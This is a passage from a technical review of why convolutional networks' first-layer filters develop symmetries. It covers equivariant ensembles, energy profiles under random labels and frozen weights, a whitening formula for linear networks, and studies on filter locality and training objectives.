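For the two autoencoders, a single matrix M captures nearly all of the effect of rotation. These networks have to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, and their images contain only four shapes from a set of eight, which makes a linear map easier to find. For galaxies and blood cells, M leaves more than half of the remaining error. None of these tests involves the early layers of a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs.

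Classifiers that used the equivariant autoencoder's features generally identified shapes, galaxy types and cell types more accurately than classifiers that used features from ordinary sparse autoencoders or group crosscoders. This was often true even when the equivariant autoencoder reconstructed the activations less well.

### Ensembles that are equivariant only on average

A group of networks can be equivariant even when none of its members is. One network has only filter A from the earlier example and adds up its rectified responses, which gives 2 for the row 0, 1, 1, 1 and 4 for the mirrored row. A second network does the same with filter B and gives 4 and 2. The average output of the two networks is 3 for both rows.

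Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that for infinitely wide networks, the average output over all random starting weights is equivariant if the training data include every transformed copy of each image. This is true at every stage of training and for inputs unlike the training data.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of ordinary width under two conditions. First, transforming the starting weights must not change how likely they are, which holds for the usual independent, normally distributed weights. Second, transforming an allowed filter must give another allowed filter. Square filters meet this condition for quarter turns, but filters with an irregular outline may not.

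A kernel and its mirror image are equally likely, and the same reasoning applies to whole networks under flips. Each network has an equally likely counterpart whose filters are mirror images of its own throughout training, so averaging the outputs over all such pairs makes the result invariant to flips. A single network can still have an irregular first layer, just as a single kernel can be lopsided when the mean kernel is symmetric.

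This is consistent with the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues. Placing the networks with filters A and B side by side gives one larger network with two channels, and a flip swaps those channels. The combined layer is therefore equivariant, even though neither network's layer is equivariant on its own.

Real ensembles contain a limited number of networks and almost never include a network's exact flipped or rotated counterpart, so they are only approximately symmetric. Gerken and Kessel still found that small ensembles were highly equivariant in tests on simulated magnets, pictures of clothing and microscope images of tissue.

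## The first layer under random labels and frozen weights

First layers trained on photographs look much alike from one network to the next. Two experiments in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) count against the obvious explanation, that the shared filters are good for recognising objects. Chowers and Weiss trained some networks on random labels, and others with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights.

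### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss compare whole layers instead of matching individual filters. They take small patches from the training images and find their principal components, a set of patterns u₁, u₂, … at right angles to one another. The patches vary most along u₁, and each later pattern captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. For photographs, the patterns resemble waves, ordered roughly from smooth to fine. Patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours have 27 components.

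The energy profile of K filters w₁ to w_K gives their root-mean-square response to each component:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

Random filters respond about equally to every component, so their profile is flat. Trained filters respond most to intermediate frequencies. These are the correlations between profiles for VGG11 networks trained on three data sets, one of them (CelebA) made up of faces:

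| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The architecture makes some difference, since a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

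### Training without useful labels or a trained first layer

A network trained on random labels can only memorise its training images, but its first layer still develops nearly the same profile as it does with true labels.

In the frozen-layer test, Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10. Freezing the first layer made less difference in deeper networks, and almost none in the deepest, on both training and validation images. The later layers evidently learned to compensate.

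The choice of first-layer filters could matter more in AlexNet than in VGG. A standard VGG first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 27 values. A random filter is as likely to respond positively as negatively, so about 32 responses typically survive the ReLU, which is usually enough to recover the patch. AlexNet has only 96 filters for patches of 363 values, so random filters would cover a much smaller part of that space.

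A frozen random layer has near-opposite filters only by chance and has no regular families of rotated filters. Deep networks can therefore classify CIFAR-10 photographs about as well without either, so the fact that many networks learn a symmetry doesn't show that it helps recognition.

The symmetries can still help during training, because gradient descent changes the first layer in whatever way reduces the error given the current later layers, even if those layers could have compensated. The rectifier explanation for opposite-polarity pairs applies to memorising images as well as recognising them, because both require the information that the pairs preserve. If the explanation is right, pairs should also form under random labels.

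### A formula for linear networks

To find where the common profile comes from, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its output is the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over all positions. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with the principal components of the patches. A finite training set still contains small accidental correlations, whose typical size is proportional to λᵢ, the root-mean-square strength of component i in the patches. Gradient descent learns from these accidents. If the starting weights are very small, the profile after t steps at learning rate η is

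eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ.

The labels do not appear in the formula. For four components and a learning rate of 0.005, it gives these profiles, scaled so that the largest value is 1:

| Strength of the component in the patches (λ) | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile after 1 step | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Profile after 100 steps | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Profile in the limit of many steps | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

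At first, the filters are most sensitive to the strongest components of the images. The peak in sensitivity then moves to weaker components, which in photographs are mostly the finer ones. In the limit, eᵢ is proportional to 1/λᵢ, so all components reach the next layer with equal strength. This is whitening, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed as the purpose of the surround in their bottleneck networks. The whitening is only partial after 100 steps in the example, when the filters have equalised the two strongest components but not the others.

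Whitening also removes correlations between positions. In photographs, the correlation between pixels ten apart is above 0.5, and random filters leave it almost unchanged. The trained first layers that Chowers and Weiss measured reduced it to about 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

The formula fits nonlinear networks well. Its correlation with their profiles averages 0.90 for five ImageNet networks, 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.1 for untrained filters. The formula has one adjustable parameter, the number of steps t, which Chowers and Weiss chose to give the best fit for each network.

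Two interventions support the account. The first strengthened a single component in every patch, and the profile learned with true labels changed as the formula predicts. The second sorted the images into ten classes by how much of the 15th component they contained, and the correlation between the profiles learned with these labels and with random ones fell to about zero. Labels can therefore shape the first layer, but the usual classes of photographs have almost no correlation with the content of individual patches.

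The proof does not fully explain why individual nonlinear networks follow the formula so closely. It treats the accidental correlations as close to their average size when the data set is large. But as the data set grows, their spread shrinks only as fast as their average, staying at about 76% of it. The smooth formula therefore describes an average over many possible labellings, and a single linear network with one output could have a much more jagged profile.

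### Different filters with the same profile

The energy profile uses squared responses, so negating a filter or mixing filters orthogonally (by a rotation or reflection in the space of filters) doesn't change it. For example, if two filters with responses a and b are replaced by filters with responses (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the squares still add up to a² + b².

Let H and V be filters of equal strength that measure horizontal and vertical change. The set H, −H, V, −V contains two opposite-polarity pairs and is also a complete family of quarter turns. The set H, H, V, V has neither property but has the same profile. Shaped noise can also match a given profile. If each filter is a sum of all the components with random signs and sizes eᵢ, the layer has the right profile but need not contain any edge detectors.

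Chowers and Weiss intended the measure to ignore such differences, because orthogonal mixing preserves the information in a linear layer's output. This no longer holds after a ReLU, since two copies of H both lose the negative responses that H and −H together preserve. The profile therefore can't show whether a layer has opposite-polarity pairs or rotated families, and its stability under random labels doesn't tell us whether those pairs or families are stable too.

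The linear model can't explain them either. All its filters receive the same gradient, so training adds the same pattern to each. If the starting weights are small, the filters end up nearly identical. If the output instead subtracted half of the filters' responses, those filters would learn the negative of the pattern, and the layer would be full of opposite pairs with the same profile as before.

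Other measures can also behave differently from the profile. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the symmetry of mean kernels varies with the task, so some regularities in the weights may depend on the labels.

### What else is known about random labels

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, published pictures of the first-layer filters that a small convolutional network learned on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. Comparing the filters by eye, they took the pictures as support for the idea that a network memorising random labels still uses patterns that the images share.

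In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved a more exact result. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, then the filters, taken over many training runs, have the same principal components as the inputs. The proof uses symmetry. Flipping the sign of one principal component in every input leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and random labels don't depend on the inputs. Training is therefore equally likely to produce a filter or the same filter with that component flipped.

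Flipping the sign of every component turns a filter into its negative, so the two are equally likely. However, the random starting weights already have this symmetry, and a single trained layer can contain a filter without its negative. The theorem therefore doesn't predict more pairs of opposite filters than chance would produce.

One experiment by Maennel and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the arrangement of filters matters. They trained a small convolutional network on random labels, which made it learn real labels faster afterwards. Replacing its first-layer filters with random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance (how strongly the weights vary together) gave almost the whole gain. Random draws form opposite pairs only by chance, so any pairs in the original layer contributed little to the faster learning.

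None of these papers measures opposite-polarity pairing or orientation families under random labels. One could test for the pairing by training AlexNet on random labels and repeating the measurement of Shang and colleagues, who found each filter's lowest cosine similarity with any other filter. Training a second network with CReLU would help isolate the cause. If nearly opposite filters appeared with ReLU but not with CReLU, the rectifier explanation would hold even when the labels are unrelated to the images.

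### The argument from convolution

*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) attributes the oriented bandpass filters in the first layer to the architecture rather than the images. These filters, like Gabor filters, respond to a limited range of frequencies and orientations.

Their argument starts from a standard fact about convolution. Applying any filter h to a wave of frequency u returns the same wave, multiplied by a number H(u) that changes only its strength and phase:

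h ∗ e^(iux) = H(u) e^(iux).

Waves are therefore the eigenfunctions of convolution, which means that convolution rescales them without changing their form. They extend across the whole image, but a network's filters are local. Multiplying a wave by a fading window, as in the Gabor formula, makes it local and gives an oriented bandpass filter. A set of these filters at different frequencies can represent any input piece by piece. Hadji and Wildes conclude that training should find these filters in every convolutional layer, whatever the data or learning rule.

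The last step is the weak one because waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any filter h, including a random one, so this property doesn't favour some filters over others. The ability to represent any input doesn't single out bandpass filters either, since any 27 linearly independent filters can represent every 3×3 colour patch. Deep networks with random first layers also do well on CIFAR-10.

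Hadji and Wildes fitted a windowed wave to every filter in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. Most root-mean-square errors were below 0.1, and the bulk were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in every later layer. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to an ideal filter produces an error of 0.04.

These fits are hard to interpret without the same figures for untrained filters, which the paper doesn't report. Many of the filters are only 3×3, and a wave with adjustable frequency, direction and window can approximate many arrangements of nine weights. If the errors are in the units of the weights, layers with small weights would have small errors whatever their filters look like.

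Hadji and Wildes also cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 simulations, in which oriented filters developed from random noise. Those networks used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The simulations show that oriented filters can develop without photographs, but they don't show that convolution produces them.

*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) presents a theory of linear convolutional networks in which the structure of the data and the structure of the network together determine how learning proceeds, in distinct stages.

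### Why the filters are local

Neither whitening nor convolution fully explains why trained filters respond to a small part of their window. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) obtained local filters without convolution by training fully connected networks, and even a single ReLU unit, to distinguish signals with short-range correlations from signals with longer-range ones. The filters became local when the signal values were close to +1 or −1, but not when they were Gaussian. The covariances can be similar in both cases, so a formula that uses only covariances can't predict the difference.

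Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, connect this to networks trained on ImageNet. They tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and high when most responses are near zero and a few are very large. The kurtosis began near zero in all three networks they studied and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, Gabor filters took shape over the same period.

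The same paper compares two methods that learn filters without labels. Principal component analysis, which uses only covariances, produces waves that extend across the whole patch. Independent component analysis, which makes the filters' responses as far from Gaussian as possible, produces local filters like AlexNet's. But the standard measures of non-Gaussianity give the same value for a filter and its negative, so they can explain why a first-layer filter looks like a Gabor filter but not why the layer also contains its negative.

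The training objective also matters. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* studies networks trained to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. The networks have one convolutional layer with 256 filters of 11×11 pixels. When the alterations were crops of a fixed size, the filters became waves that filled the window, whether the training images were photographs, random noise or overlapping shapes. When the alteration was a left-right flip, the filters became mirror-symmetric. A richer mixture of flips, variable crops and colour changes produced much more local filters. All these networks used the same convolution, so convolution alone can't determine the filters' shape or symmetry.

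*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar result in a deeper network, a ResNet-34 trained to imitate a teacher network that receives data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. When the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, its first-layer filters were unusually smooth and more alike across the three colour channels, with an average correlation of 0.747. Adding the true labels lowered the correlation to 0.544, close to that of an ordinary network. A different training signal can therefore change the filters, even though random labels may leave the energy profile nearly unchanged.
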